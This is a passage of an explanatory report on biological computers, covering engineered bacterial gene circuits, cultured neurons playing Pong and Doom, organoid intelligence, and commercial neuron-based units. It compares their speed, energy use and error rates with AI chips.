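Cross-talk limits the number of gates in a cell. A chip can use the same kind of transistor billions of times because wires keep the signals apart. In a cell, a repressor diffuses and can bind to any promoter that matches it, so each gate needs its own repressor that doesn't affect the other gates. The gates also need compatible signal levels for on and off. Goñi-Moreno (2024), in *Biocomputation*, notes that there is no common standard for these levels, so one gate's "on" may be too weak to trigger the next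 gate.

Every added gene also burdens the cell by using polymerase, ribosomes and energy that the cell needs to grow. In an early version of Shin and colleagues' circuits, a mutation had raised the number of copies of the circuit DNA fivefold. The gates worked better at first, but the cells grew poorly in some states, and in longer experiments they picked up mutations that broke the circuits. The team eventually redesigned the gates and started again.

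Natural selection makes this problem worse. The final experiment lasted 88 hours, or about 130 cell divisions. If a mutation that broke the circuit let a cell divide 10% faster, its descendants would divide about 143 times in that time, and the ratio of broken to working cells would grow by a factor of 2^13, or about 8,000. The redesigned circuits avoided this by using fewer of the cell's resources. Only one picked up a mutation, which did no harm during the experiment.

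Goñi-Moreno says that a fairly large logic function in one cell may take six to eight genes, while *E. coli* has more than 4,000. He takes this as a sign that researchers have barely begun to use the computing power of cells. Many of those genes keep the cell alive, though, so they aren't spare capacity the way unused transistors would be.

### The largest circuits so far

Shin and colleagues engineered *E. coli* to do the job of a 1974 Texas Instruments chip that controlled which of seven segments lit up to form each digit on a calculator. They made seven strains, one for each segment, with up to 12 repressors per strain. Four chemicals represented the digit in binary, and a strain glowed if its segment should be lit.

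All seven strains gave the right answer for all 16 combinations of the chemicals. But the researchers had to wash the cells and add new chemicals for every digit, and allowed eight hours for each digit. The strains also didn't communicate, so the system was seven small, separate circuits.

Spreading one circuit over several kinds of cell can reduce cross-talk and burden, because the same repressor can do a different job in each kind and each cell carries only a few of the added genes. *Scaling up genetic circuit design for cellular computing* describes a circuit that added binary digits using 22 gates in nine types of mammalian cell, the most complex system at the time of the 2018 review. The signals between cells then become the difficulty. *Emergent digital bio-computation through spatial diffusion and engineered bacteria* points out that in a liquid culture every "wire" needs its own signalling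 molecule, and these can interfere with each other too.

Millacura, Largey and French (2019), in *ParAlleL*, instead built a three-bit adder from small circuits working in parallel, each of which responded to a different combination of inputs. This requires much less genetic engineering, but the number of combinations doubles with every extra input bit, from eight for three bits to more than four billion for 32.

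The largest gene circuit so far appears to be one that computes part of MD5, an algorithm that turns a message into a short code. In *Partitioning of a 2-bit hash function across 66 communicating cells*, Padmakumar, Sun and colleagues (2024) reduced the algorithm's numbers from 32 bits to 2. One round took 110 gates, which their software divided among 66 strains of *E. coli*, an average of fewer than two per strain. They had to add about 1.1 million base pairs of DNA in total.

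They tested the strains individually to check that each combined its inputs correctly and passed the right signal to the next. *Genomically encoded logic gates and cell-cell communication devices* (Padmakumar, 2023) describes an earlier version with 65 strains, which used separate reporter cells to check the signals. These tests are good evidence that the parts work, but running the whole circuit at once would be harder, since 66 populations would have to stay in balance while they grew. Even if the whole circuit ran, it would have only 110 gates, fewer than a single FLOP usually takes.

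### Counting a bacterium's operations

Semiconductor researchers Victor Zhirnov and Ralph Cavin compared an *E. coli* cell, about a cubic micrometre in volume, with the best electronic device of similar size that they thought possible. They treated the cell as a computer whose task is to build a copy of itself, and found that it did far better than the device.

The memory comparison is based on the spacing of the parts. The bases in DNA are 0.34 nanometres apart, while the critical size for electronic memory is taken to be about 5 nanometres. This gives DNA about 10^19 bits per cubic centimetre and electronics about 10^16.

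To count operations, they estimated that specifying the correct place of every molecule in a cell would take about 10^11 bits. The cell can copy itself in 40 minutes, so they credited it with processing

10^11 bits ÷ 2,400 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^7 bits per second.

The cell uses about 1.4 × 10^-13 watts, which comes to 3.4 × 10^-10 joules over the 40 minutes, or 3.4 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Zhirnov and Cavin estimate that an electronic device usually uses more than 100 kT of energy per operation. The table uses their figures for both the cell and the electronic device.

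| Measure | Bacterium | Silicon |
|---|---|---|
| Memory in a cubic micrometre | 10^7 bits | 10^4 bits |
| Energy per bit or device operation | 3.4 × 10^-21 joules | 4 × 10^-19 joules |
| Bits or operations per second at 1.4 × 10^-13 watts | 4 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^5 |

They attribute the energy gap mainly to communication. A chip spends most of its energy pushing electrons through wires, and longer wires need more electrons. In a cell, heat makes molecules drift to where they are needed, in any direction and without a fixed path, which uses none of the cell's own energy. But with no wires to keep signals apart, the same drifting causes the cross-talk that keeps gene circuits small.

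Some popular comparisons go much further, such as a caption in R&D World claiming that *E. coli* computes 1,000 times faster than the most powerful computer chip and has 100 million times the memory density. Neither figure follows from Zhirnov and Cavin's numbers. Their bacterium processes 4 × 10^7 bits per second, while a single silicon gate can switch about 10^9 times per second, and they give DNA memory a 1,000-fold advantage.

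### Could a programmer use those operations?

By Zhirnov and Cavin's count, 2.4 billion bacteria would process 10^17 bits per second, which matches Bostrom's estimate for the brain. They would fill 2.4 cubic millimetres and use about a third of a milliwatt. However, they could serve as a computer of that power only if a program could use those bits.

The cell probably never processes most of the 10^11 bits. If it processed all of them, its energy use per bit would be only 1.2 times the Landauer limit, even including all the energy it uses to stay alive. Kempes and colleagues found that building proteins, one of the cell's most efficient processes, takes about 26 times the minimum energy. A whole cell is unlikely to be so much closer to the limit than its ribosomes.

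The count includes a position for every molecule, but many molecules in a cell drift at random, and two daughter cells can work equally well with their proteins in different positions. Counting only the amino acid sequences gives a much smaller number. A bacterium with 3 million proteins of 300 amino acids each contains 9 × 10^8 amino acids. At 4.3 bits for each choice among 20 types, that is about 4 × 10^9 bits, or 4% of the total. Most of those bits are repeats, since the cell makes many copies of each protein from the same gene.

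The remaining work is real, but a programmer can't redirect it. A ribosome that is adding an amino acid to a protein isn't available to multiply two numbers. A better measure of usable computation is the number of gates that researchers have put into a cell and how often those gates can change. Taking all 12 repressors in one of Shin and colleagues' larger circuits as gates that each work once every eight hours gives

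12 ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^-4 gate operations per second.

This is a hundred-billionth of Zhirnov and Cavin's figure. If all 12 gates worked at the fastest measured rate, about once every five minutes, it would still be about a billionth.

The energy comparison then reverses as well. Each gate operation uses about 3.4 × 10^-10 joules (the cell's power divided by its gate operations per second), roughly 3,000 times what Nvidia's B200 chip uses for a complete 4-bit arithmetic operation. Reaching Carlsmith's central guess would take 10^17 to 10^18 gate operations per second, or about 2.4 × 10^20 to 2.4 × 10^21 bacteria. Packed solid, they would fill 240 to 2,400 cubic metres and use 34 to 340 megawatts. They would also need to exchange results, which is already difficult with 66 strains.

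Future circuits could close some of this gap by using more of the cell's own chemistry. Memory, for instance, might not need much space. If each cell could hold any of 16 states, it would store four bits, and the 10^14 bytes that Moravec attributes to the brain's synapses would fit in about 200 millilitres of tightly packed bacteria. But the computer would have to find and read individual cells among 200 trillion. Garfinkel describes a project at MIT that aimed to organise a teaspoon of bacteria into a parallel computer, but he also asks how anyone would program it.

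### Cellular supremacy

Many researchers don't think cells should compete with chips on speed. In *Pathways to cellular supremacy in biocomputing*, Grozinger, Amos and colleagues (2019) proposed looking for problems that cells can solve in practice and conventional computers can't. They called this goal "cellular supremacy", after quantum supremacy in quantum computing. They conceded that cells would inevitably fall short on speed and cost in tasks suited to silicon, and thought supremacy unlikely in discrete mathematics, email or reading documents.

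Grozinger and colleagues argue that copying electronic logic wastes five abilities of cells. Cells can change their internal structure in response to signals, make use of random variation, run many processes at once, represent information by amounts instead of only 0 and 1, and evolve. A community of cells could also change its members and connections during a computation to suit the problem.

Some of these features are less distinctive than they sound. Conventional computers already run randomised algorithms and can simulate evolution. Evolution in a real culture is hard to direct because it favours fast-growing cells, which may be the ones whose circuits have broken. Grozinger and colleagues describe engineering evolution to compute on its own inside cells as an unsolved challenge. They also say there is still no formal framework for arguing that a cell computes, which makes it hard to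 define a test of supremacy.

The argument is much stronger for tasks inside living matter. Goñi-Moreno gives the example of two pollutants that together endanger plants. A bacterium living among the plants could detect the combination, start to remedy it, and multiply where needed. A bacterium's small size also helps. The biophysicist Sangram Bagh told Scienceline that nobody can shrink a silicon computer, with its circuits and battery, to that size.

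However, detecting two pollutants takes a single AND gate. The bacterium's advantage is that it can sense and make chemicals where a chip can't easily go. Grozinger and colleagues wanted supremacy to come from a different kind of computation, which this example doesn't show. Such work may still be the most useful thing cell computers do.

In *Cellular Gate Technology*, Knight and Sussman (1997) admitted that their proposed gene logic was slow, and intended it for controlling cells that sense and act on their surroundings. Tom Knight, one of the field's founders, told Garfinkel that it was a mistake to see cell computers as replacements for existing ones. He compared them to the process-control computer in a chemical factory, or "the computer that makes your beer for you". A brewery controller can take hours to make a decision because fermentation takes days.

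Knight wasn't worried about the slow speed of gene circuits. He said researchers had begun with genes because they understood them relatively well, and that faster biological systems, such as nerve cells that respond in milliseconds, would be harder to engineer.

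## Living neurons grown on chips

Nerve cells avoid two of the problems that hold back gene circuits. They respond in milliseconds, and each one sends its signal along its own fibre to particular cells, so the signals stay separate. Companies already sell and rent out computers that contain living human neurons. The neurons in these computers connect to one another without help, but engineers then have to get useful work out of connections that nobody designed.

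### The loop between cells and software

The human neurons usually start as blood or skin cells. Technicians turn these into stem cells, which can keep dividing, and then into neurons. They place the neurons on a microelectrode array, a grid of tiny electrodes that both stimulates cells and records their firing. The system then repeats a loop:

1. Software called an encoder turns the current situation, such as the position of a ball in a game, into electrical pulses at chosen electrodes.
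2. The neurons fire in response and set off other neurons.
3. The electrodes record the firing, and software called a decoder turns it into an action.
4. The software works out the result of the action and sends the neurons a feedback signal.

An ordinary computer does most of this, so a good result doesn't necessarily mean that the neurons did any difficult computation. Suppose the encoder computed the right move, then stimulated the left side of the array for "left" and the right side for "right". Neurons that only fired near the active electrode would be enough for perfect play. Judging the cells' contribution requires knowing how much work the encoder and decoder do, and whether either of them learns during training.

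### Pong in a dish

In the best-known experiment, described in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) connected neurons to the fairly simple video game Pong, in which a player moves a paddle to meet a ball. They called the system DishBrain. Each array held either about 800,000 cells from mouse embryos or about a million derived from human stem cells.

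Eight electrodes carried the ball's position. The electrode used represented the ball's height, and the pulse rate, from 4 to 40 per second, represented its distance from the paddle. Firing in one part of the array moved the paddle up, and firing in another moved it down. The software adjusted for differences in activity between these parts, but it didn't learn to play.

After a hit, all the electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the culture received four seconds of unpredictable pulses, and the ball restarted in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues based this feedback on the free energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston. It predicts that a living system acts in ways that make its sensations more predictable, so the neurons should come to avoid misses. They also discuss a simpler explanation, in which regular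 pulses stabilise the connections between neurons and irregular pulses disrupt them.

The researchers compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen, over 399 sessions. The controls were arrays without cells, resting cultures that moved the paddle but received no information about the ball, and software that moved the paddle at random. Only the mouse and human cultures that received information about the ball improved, and both ended with longer average rallies than any of the controls.

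The improvement was small. Cosmos reported that the system hit the ball only slightly more often than it missed. The human cultures began significantly worse than the empty arrays, so part of their progress was catching up. By the end they had more long rallies than the random software, but not significantly more than the empty arrays or the resting cultures. The 138 human sessions came from only 11 cultures, but the significance test seems to have treated every session as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it was.

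A second experiment is more convincing. Kagan and colleagues kept the signals for the ball's position but varied what happened after a miss. One group of cultures received the unpredictable pulses, another received no stimulation until the ball restarted, and for the third the ball bounced and play continued. Only the group with unpredictable pulses improved significantly during a session. So information about the ball wasn't enough by itself to produce improvement, although the groups also differed in how much stimulation they received.

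Kagan and colleagues found no robust improvement from one session to the next over several days, and the cultures seemed to start learning afresh each time. The researchers suggest that cells from the cortex may be poorly suited to long-term memory, and that other types of neuron might do better.

### The dispute over "sentience"

Critics objected more to the paper's title and conclusions than to its data. In *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (2023), 30 scientists, including Balci and Ben Hamed, challenged the claim that a single layer of neurons had displayed intelligent and sentient behaviour. Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, was milder in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study in which human and mouse neurons* (2022). She considered the experiment robust, but described the results as simple circuit responses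 that were not very surprising, since neurons in the brain also change their firing in response to input.

Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, replied that they had used "sentience" in a narrow technical sense, defined in the original paper as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. They accepted that they had left out some earlier research and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

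By that definition, calling a culture sentient gives little indication of whether it feels anything or understands a game. Even "playing Pong" partly describes the software, because the same pulses and responses could have controlled an on-screen thermostat. There is decent evidence for the narrower claim that feedback changed how the cultures responded within minutes, though this was not entirely new. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* (Buntz, 2026) traces robots controlled by cultured rat neurons back to about 1999, and mentions 25,000 rat neurons that learned to fly a simulated fighter jet in 2004.

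Cortical Labs, the Australian company behind DishBrain, also claims that neurons need less training data than conventional AI. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* finds that, given the same short amount of play, the Pong cultures did better than several programs that learn by trial and error. Such programs usually need a lot of practice when they start from nothing, so the short playing time favoured the neurons. A few lines of code could also move the paddle towards the ball without any training.

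### Letting software learn to read the cells

Brainoware, which Feng Guo of Indiana University Bloomington and his colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves more of the learning to software. It uses a brain organoid, a small ball of neurons and supporting cells, as the "reservoir" in reservoir computing. *Neuromorphic Devices and Computing for Sensing, Memory, and Control* describes a reservoir as a complex network with fixed connections. The network turns each input into a complicated pattern of activity, and only the decoder that reads this pattern has to be trained.

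Exclusive-or is a simple example of why this can help. A decoder that only adds up weighted signals cannot calculate it from the inputs A and B alone. But suppose one neuron, C, happens to fire only when both inputs arrive. The decoder can then calculate

A + B − 2C,

which is 1 if exactly one input is present and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to design neuron C. A large network probably contains something similar, and training gives it the right weight. The activity also takes time to die down, so the reservoir holds a brief trace of earlier inputs, which is useful for sounds and other signals that unfold over time.

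Brainoware reached 78% accuracy on a speech-recognition task, according to *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing*. It scored 0.82 at predicting the output of a chaotic equation, where 1 would be perfect. The decoders were logistic and linear regression, both standard statistical methods. *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms* reports that speech accuracy rose from about 51% to 78% after training, and that connections within the organoid changed. The organoid may therefore have learned something too, but the accuracy figure doesn't separate its contribution from the decoder's. Separating them would require running the same decoder once without the organoid and once with a simulated reservoir, which an ordinary computer can run with little computing power.

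More recent experiments also use reservoirs. AlphaGalileo's *Living Brain Cells Enable Machine Learning Computations* (2026) describes a machine-learning system in which cultured neurons produced complex signals over time. A group at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln has trained neurons to play the racing game Mario Kart, according to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's *Bilim insanları peşine düştü... İnsanların yerini yapay zeka alacak! Beyin hücreleri*. Training the neurons for the whole task could take days, but training only a decoder took minutes. In unpublished work, the system reportedly retained its Mario Kart skills after training on other tasks. However, if the group saved the decoder's weights for each game, much of that memory could be in an ordinary computer file.

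FinalSpark, a Swiss company, rents out organoids for experiments over the internet, which makes experiments much easier to start. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* gives a price of $1,000 a month. Each organoid connects to eight electrodes, which give only a very coarse view of what its thousands of neurons are doing. Researchers can also reward the organoid with dopamine or serotonin, chemicals that neurons use to signal to one another.

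### Doom

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots enemies. Sean Cole, an independent developer, connected the neurons to the game in about a week, according to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*. The neurons played like a beginner, and their character died often.

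Ordinary software did far more here than in the Pong experiment. Buntz (2026) explains in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* that one neural network on a separate computer turned the game's images into pulses, and another network, the decoder, turned counts of the neurons' firing into moves. Both networks learned during training. Cole warned in his notes that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it could learn to choose the moves itself and make little use of the cells.

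Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the combined system outperformed the learning algorithm alone, which suggests that the cells helped. Cole included settings that replace the neurons' signal with random noise or zeros. Buntz used these settings in a test where software stood in for the living neurons. On the main computer, the system passed a modest score threshold in 27% of episodes with the normal signal, 7% with noise and 8% with zeros, but it never killed an enemy.

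Buntz concludes that the decoder wasn't playing without using its input. That seems right, but the test also suggests that the cells may not be necessary. The system did best in 27% of episodes without any neurons, so its software can evidently learn from a structured signal that no living cell produced. Results also varied greatly with the random starting values. To find out what the neurons add, researchers would need to repeat the test with a living culture and compare the results with those from an artificial signal of similar complexity.

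| System | Cells | What the software does | What could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| DishBrain | Flat layer of about a million cells | Uses set rules for pulses and paddle movements | The cells |
| Brainoware | Organoid | Trains a regression to read the firing | The decoder, and perhaps the organoid |
| *Doom* | About 200,000 neurons | Trains neural networks to send pulses and choose moves | Both networks, and perhaps the cells |

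The systems that perform more impressive tasks also rely more on software that learns. So DishBrain is still the clearest evidence that the cells themselves learn, even though Pong is a much easier game than *Doom*.

### The organoid intelligence programme

Some researchers want to go much further. Thomas Hartung of Johns Hopkins University and his team coined the term "organoid intelligence", according to *Opportunities and Challenges of Brain-on-a-Chip Interfaces*. They hope that organoids connected to computers will keep learning as they work, make fast decisions and use very little energy. *First Organoid Intelligence (OI) workshop to form an OI community* adds the scientific aim of studying how an organoid's connections change as it learns.

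Lena Smirnova, Hartung and their colleagues set out the programme in a 2023 paper. They compared the brain with Frontier, an American supercomputer, and estimated that each performs about 10^18 FLOP per second. Frontier used 21 megawatts and the brain at most 20 watts, about a millionth as much. Guo likewise told Scientific American that silicon would need at least a million times as much power to match a brain.

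The million-fold gap depends on both the estimate of the brain's computing power and the chip. The figure of 10^18 operations per second is a thousand times Carlsmith's central guess for the brain, and Frontier was built for high-precision scientific work. If Nvidia's B200 draws 1,000 watts and runs at full speed on 4-bit numbers, 10^18 operations per second would take about 110 kilowatts, or 5,500 times the brain's power. Carlsmith's 10^15 would take about 110 watts, less than six times the brain's power. In practice, chips often need more power than this because the work requires higher precision or leaves some circuits idle.

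A brain's efficiency also doesn't necessarily carry over to an organoid. Hartung said in 2023 that organoids had about 50,000 cells and would need about 10 million for this work. A human brain has about 8,600 times that many neurons. The plan was to supply larger organoids through tiny fluid channels, surround them with electrodes, and eventually connect them to each other and to sensors.

The first difficulty is getting oxygen to the cells. An ordinary organoid has no blood supply, so oxygen has to soak in from its surface, and cells deep inside can die. An organoid with 200 times as many cells would be nearly six times as wide if the cells were packed equally tightly, so it would need something like blood vessels. Recording the neurons' activity is also difficult, because a flat electrode array touches only the neurons near one surface. Electrodes wrapped around the organoid would reach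 more of the surface, but most of the neurons would still be inside.

### Computers with neurons in them

Cortical Labs sells a desktop unit called the CL1, which holds living neurons on an electrode array and has equipment to feed them, control their temperature and remove waste. TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom* (2026) says each unit has 59 electrodes and costs $35,000, or $20,000 when bought in a rack. The company shipped the first 115 units in 2025. The neurons live for up to about six months and then need replacing.

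In March 2026 Cortical Labs unveiled a site in Melbourne, planned for 120 units. A second site followed in Singapore, where the National University of Singapore's medical school showed guests a rack of 20 units on 6 August (NUS Medicine, 2026). The school is working with Cortical Labs and the data-centre company DayOne, and they may eventually expand the Singapore project to 1,000 units. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) described the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

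NUS Medicine presents the rack as a way to provide AI capacity with much less electricity, but its announcement gave no energy figures, as Stan's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (2026) points out. Cortical Labs says a CL1 uses about 25 watts and a full rack 800 to 1,000 watts. An AI rack can use more than 100 kilowatts, though it also does a great deal of computing. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) notes that nobody has published a benchmark showing how much computing the neurons in a CL1 do for its 25 watts.

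Even the number of neurons is unclear. IO+ says each CL1 contains about 800,000, which would give the Singapore rack 16 million. The company's own *Doom* video says "around 200,000", as does Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers*, which would give the rack 4 million. TechSpot suggests the larger numbers come from coverage of DishBrain. Scientific American says a unit "can house" about 800,000 neurons but that 200,000 played *Doom*, so 800,000 may be the capacity and 200,000 the number in use. Neither figure is certain for the Singapore units.

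The claims about energy also conflict. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, has said the system uses less energy than a handheld calculator, which cannot be true of a 25-watt unit. He may have meant the neurons alone. A human brain uses about 0.23 billionths of a watt per neuron. At that rate, 200,000 neurons would use less than 50 millionths of a watt, and the equipment around them would use nearly all of the 25 watts.

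A generous estimate of the CL1's computing power is possible without a benchmark. If a brain's 86 billion neurons perform 10^15 FLOP per second, and neurons in a dish compute as much as neurons in a brain, then a CL1 performs about 2 to 9 billion FLOP per second, and roughly 10^8 to 4 × 10^8 FLOP per joule. A B200 performs about 9 × 10^12 low-precision operations per joule at full speed, so on these assumptions it is more than 20,000 times as efficient as the CL1.

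### As many neurons as a brain

Matching the number of neurons in a human brain would take

86 billion ÷ 800,000 = 107,500 units,

or 430,000 units if each contained 200,000 neurons. The table shows what that would require, using 25 watts and the rack price of $20,000 for each unit.

| Neurons per unit | Units | Power | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 | 107,500 | 2.7 megawatts | $2.2 billion |
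| 200,000 | 430,000 | 10.8 megawatts | $8.6 billion |

A brain uses about 20 watts, so the units would need between 130,000 and 540,000 times as much power. If each culture lasted six months, staff would have to replace about 590 to 2,400 of them every day. In the Pong experiments, one type of human neuron culture took about 80 days to become active enough to use, although a faster method took two or three weeks.

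Future units could greatly reduce these costs by using one life-support system for many cultures and by growing denser cultures, which would put more neurons on each chip. The harder problem is that 86 billion neurons in separate dishes would not form a brain.

A brain's abilities depend on how its neurons are connected. During development, chemical signals guide neurons into layers and regions, and fibres grow between distant areas. Experience then strengthens some connections and removes others. The neurons in DishBrain settled at random in a flat layer, and Kagan and colleagues acknowledge that this structure is very simple even compared with a small animal's brain. IO+ compares the 16 million neurons in the Singapore rack to the number in a frog's brain. A frog can see an insect, judge its distance and catch it, but nobody has shown that the rack can do anything comparable.

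Engineers could connect the dishes electronically, but the electrodes would limit what the dishes could exchange. A CL1 has 59 electrodes, so each one serves between 3,400 and 13,600 neurons. If every electrode reported 1,000 times a second whether it had detected firing, a unit would send out about 59,000 bits, or 7,400 bytes, per second. A B200 reads about a billion times as much from its memory each second. Neurons in the same dish can signal to each other without the electrodes, so much of the computing could stay within each dish, but large parts of a brain exchange far more than 59 channels could carry.

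More electrodes would help, and arrays with thousands already exist. Someone would still have to decide which neurons in one dish should connect to which in another. Training might produce useful connections, as it does in artificial neural networks, but nobody has shown that a method like DishBrain's feedback can do this across even a few cultures, let alone 100,000.

### Copying skills, and the welfare of the cells

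Nobody can yet copy a culture's skills the way a company copies a language model's weights, because those skills depend on the strengths of the connections between its neurons. An electrode array records firing but doesn't measure the strength of each connection, and there is no practical way to set those strengths in a new culture. Each culture would have to learn for itself, and its skills would be lost when it died. A lifespan of six months leaves little time for the long training that current AI needs.

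A trained decoder is easy to copy, but it may not work with another culture, whose neurons are connected differently. Even the same culture can change from day to day, so the decoder may need retraining. Reservoir computing makes this retraining fairly quick, but it leaves most of the learned skill in silicon.

Neurons also raise a question about suffering that DNA circuits and engineered bacteria hardly raise. In *Playing Brains*, Milford, Shaw and Starke (2023) argue that if DishBrain's creators are right about how it works, its design might risk causing artificial suffering, and they recommend caution. DishBrain's training relies on a signal that the culture is supposed to avoid. Kagan told *Scientific American* that the *Doom* system isn't an animal or even as complex as an insect, and that asking whether it likes the game is like asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

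Avoiding a signal is weak evidence of suffering, since very simple programs can do it too. Current cultures also lack most of the brain structures that scientists associate with feeling. But researchers in the programme aim to build larger and more brainlike systems, and the features that might make these better at learning could also make suffering more likely. A developer who grew something close to a human brain would find it much harder to treat it as ordinary computer hardware.

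## The proposals compared on speed, energy, error and manufacture

None of the seven proposals has produced a machine that computes nearly as fast as an AI chip. The table compares them with Nvidia's B200, using the chip's rated speed and assuming it draws 1,000 watts. The kind of operation differs in almost every row, so the rates don't measure the same amount of work.

| Proposal | Operation | Claimed per second | Demonstrated per second | Joules per operation | Step time | Errors | Input and output | Status |
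|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rod-logic nanocomputer | Computer instruction | 10^9 per unit | None | 6 × 10^-17 | 1 nanosecond | Unknown | Not worked out | Modelled |
| Self-assembled chip | 16-bit operation | 2.5 × 10^18 | None | 1.4 × 10^-12 | 0.4 microseconds | 5 of 11 DNA-placed transistors failed | Electrical | Single transistors built |
| DNA automata | Change of state | 3.3 × 10^14 per spoonful | 6.6 × 10^10 per microlitre | 1.4 × 10^-19 | 20 to 45 seconds | 0.1% to 0.5% per step | DNA in, gel reading out | Built |
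| DNA neural network | Multiplication or addition | None | 0.003 | 10^-3 with reheating | Hours | 19% to 47% of digits wrong in the learning network | DNA in, fluorescence out | Built |
| Motor-protein maze | Filament crossing a junction | 10^9 (target) | 23 | 2 to 5 × 10^-14 | 1 second | Under 0.02% to 0.9% per junction | Channel pattern in, microscope count out | Built |
| Engineered bacteria | Logic gate | 4 × 10^7 bits per cell | 0.0004 per cell | 3.4 × 10^-10 | 5 minutes to 7 hours | None in 16 test inputs | Chemicals in, glow out | Built |
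| Neurons on a chip | FLOP equivalent | 2 to 9 × 10^9 per unit (estimated) | No benchmark | 3 × 10^-9 to 10^-8 | 1 millisecond | Missed almost half the balls in Pong | Electrical pulses | On sale |
| Nvidia B200 | 4-bit FLOP | 9 × 10^15 | About 3 × 10^13 for a single user | 10^-13 | 1 nanosecond | Negligible | Electronic | On sale |

The estimates of speed and energy for neurons are the least certain. They start from Carlsmith's central guess of 10^15 FLOP per second for a whole brain and assume that neurons compute as much in a dish as in a brain. A comment on the forum post *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* argues against any conversion of this kind, because FLOP per second is a precise measure of a whole system's performance and can't be compared with a count of "synaptic ops".

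Every working biocomputer in the table takes at least a millisecond per step. The two designs with faster steps exist only as calculations, though some individual transistors have been built.

Of the machines built so far, the DNA automata and the motor-protein maze use the least energy per operation, but their parts work independently. In the DNA neural network, the bacteria and the neural cultures, parts pass results to one another, but each operation uses at least thousands of times as much energy as one on the B200. So nobody has yet shown a biocomputer that uses very little energy and also combines the results of its parts.

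If someone could connect the DNA automata and each FLOP took 1,000 steps, they would use about 1.4 × 10^-16 joules per FLOP, roughly an 800th of what the B200 uses. But at an error rate of 0.1% per step, all 1,000 steps would be right only 37% of the time.

### Why slow processors can use less energy

Slowness has one real benefit. A computer can reach the Landauer limit only by working infinitely slowly, and finishing sooner takes extra energy. Konopik, Korten and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*, start from the best case, in which

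energy per operation = kT ln 2 + a/t.

Here t is the time one operation takes, and a is a constant that depends on the hardware. Suppose a job has N operations and must finish within time D. A single processor has to complete each operation in D/N, so the second term becomes aN/D. With one processor for every operation, each operation can take the full time D, so the second term is a/D for any N.

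The energy per operation is the Landauer limit plus a second term, a constant a divided by the time the operation takes. Konopik and colleagues estimated a at about 10^-20 joule-seconds from Intel's Xeon Phi, a processor with 60 cores that run at about a billion cycles per second. At a nanosecond per operation, the second term is 10^-11 joules, about 3 billion times the Landauer limit. At one second per operation, it would be 10^-20 joules, and the total would be about four times the limit. A billion of these slow processors could therefore do as many operations per second as one fast processor, using about a billionth of the energy.

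Under the formula, doubling the power lets the ideal parallel computer do twice as much work by the deadline, but lets a very fast serial computer do only about 1.4 times as much as before.

Going from a chip measured at a nanosecond per step to one that takes a second is a large extrapolation, because transistors leak current while they wait. Konopik and colleagues treat leakage as a fixed amount of energy per operation, assuming that voltage falls in step with speed and that idle processors go into deep sleep. They warn that their model of leakage may fail at low power. A transistor halfway through a one-second operation can't go into deep sleep, and if it leaked a billionth of a watt, it would lose 10^-9 joules in that second, 100 times the energy of the fast operation.

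DNA does better here, because a strand uses no energy before it binds to a partner. Konopik and colleagues suggest that DNA and motor-protein computers may already be closer to their ideal than electronic ones. Living cells do use energy while idle. A bacterium uses about 1.4 × 10^-13 watts whether or not its gates are switching, so a cell with slower gates uses more energy per operation.

The job also has to split up well. If a fraction s of the operations must run one after another, the second term is larger than for a fully parallel job by a factor of

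(s√N + √(1 − s))².

For a job of 10^12 operations, having just 1% of them in sequence multiplies the second term by about 100 million.

Communication adds operations too, and since the deadline is fixed, every processor has to work faster to fit them in. The second term therefore grows with the square of the extra work. Konopik and colleagues found that the parallel computer keeps its advantage as long as the overhead grows more slowly than n^(3/2), where n is the number of processors. If every processor sent a message to every other, the overhead would grow as n² and the advantage would disappear. If each had a fixed number of partners, as neurons roughly do, the overhead would grow only in proportion to n. That would be acceptable in principle, but 1,000 messages for every useful operation would multiply the second term by about a million.

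All of this also applies to non-biological computers. Konopik and colleagues say that rising power use has pushed chipmakers towards parallel processors over the past two decades, and they recommend going further, with very large numbers of small cores. *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (2026) finds that a reversible computer also uses less energy on any fixed sequence of steps when it runs them more slowly, so the most energy-efficient schedule uses all the time available.

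*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) derives a computer's maximum speed from the total energy it contains, rather than the energy it turns into heat. Dividing that energy among more gates slows each gate in proportion, so running more gates in parallel leaves the total rate unchanged. This limit is too high to matter in practice for any of the seven proposals.

### What the energy figures leave out

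The lowest energy figures usually cover only the reaction that does the computing. The next table adds one missing item for each of three machines.

| Machine | Computing part alone | With the missing item | Missing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adleman's DNA search | 5 × 10^-20 joules per join | 1.3 × 10^-8 joules per join | Heating cycles in the first filter |
| DNA automata | 1.4 × 10^-19 joules per step | About 10^-17 joules per step | Making the input DNA |
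| Neurons in a CL1 | Less than 50 microwatts | 25 watts | Life support and electronics |

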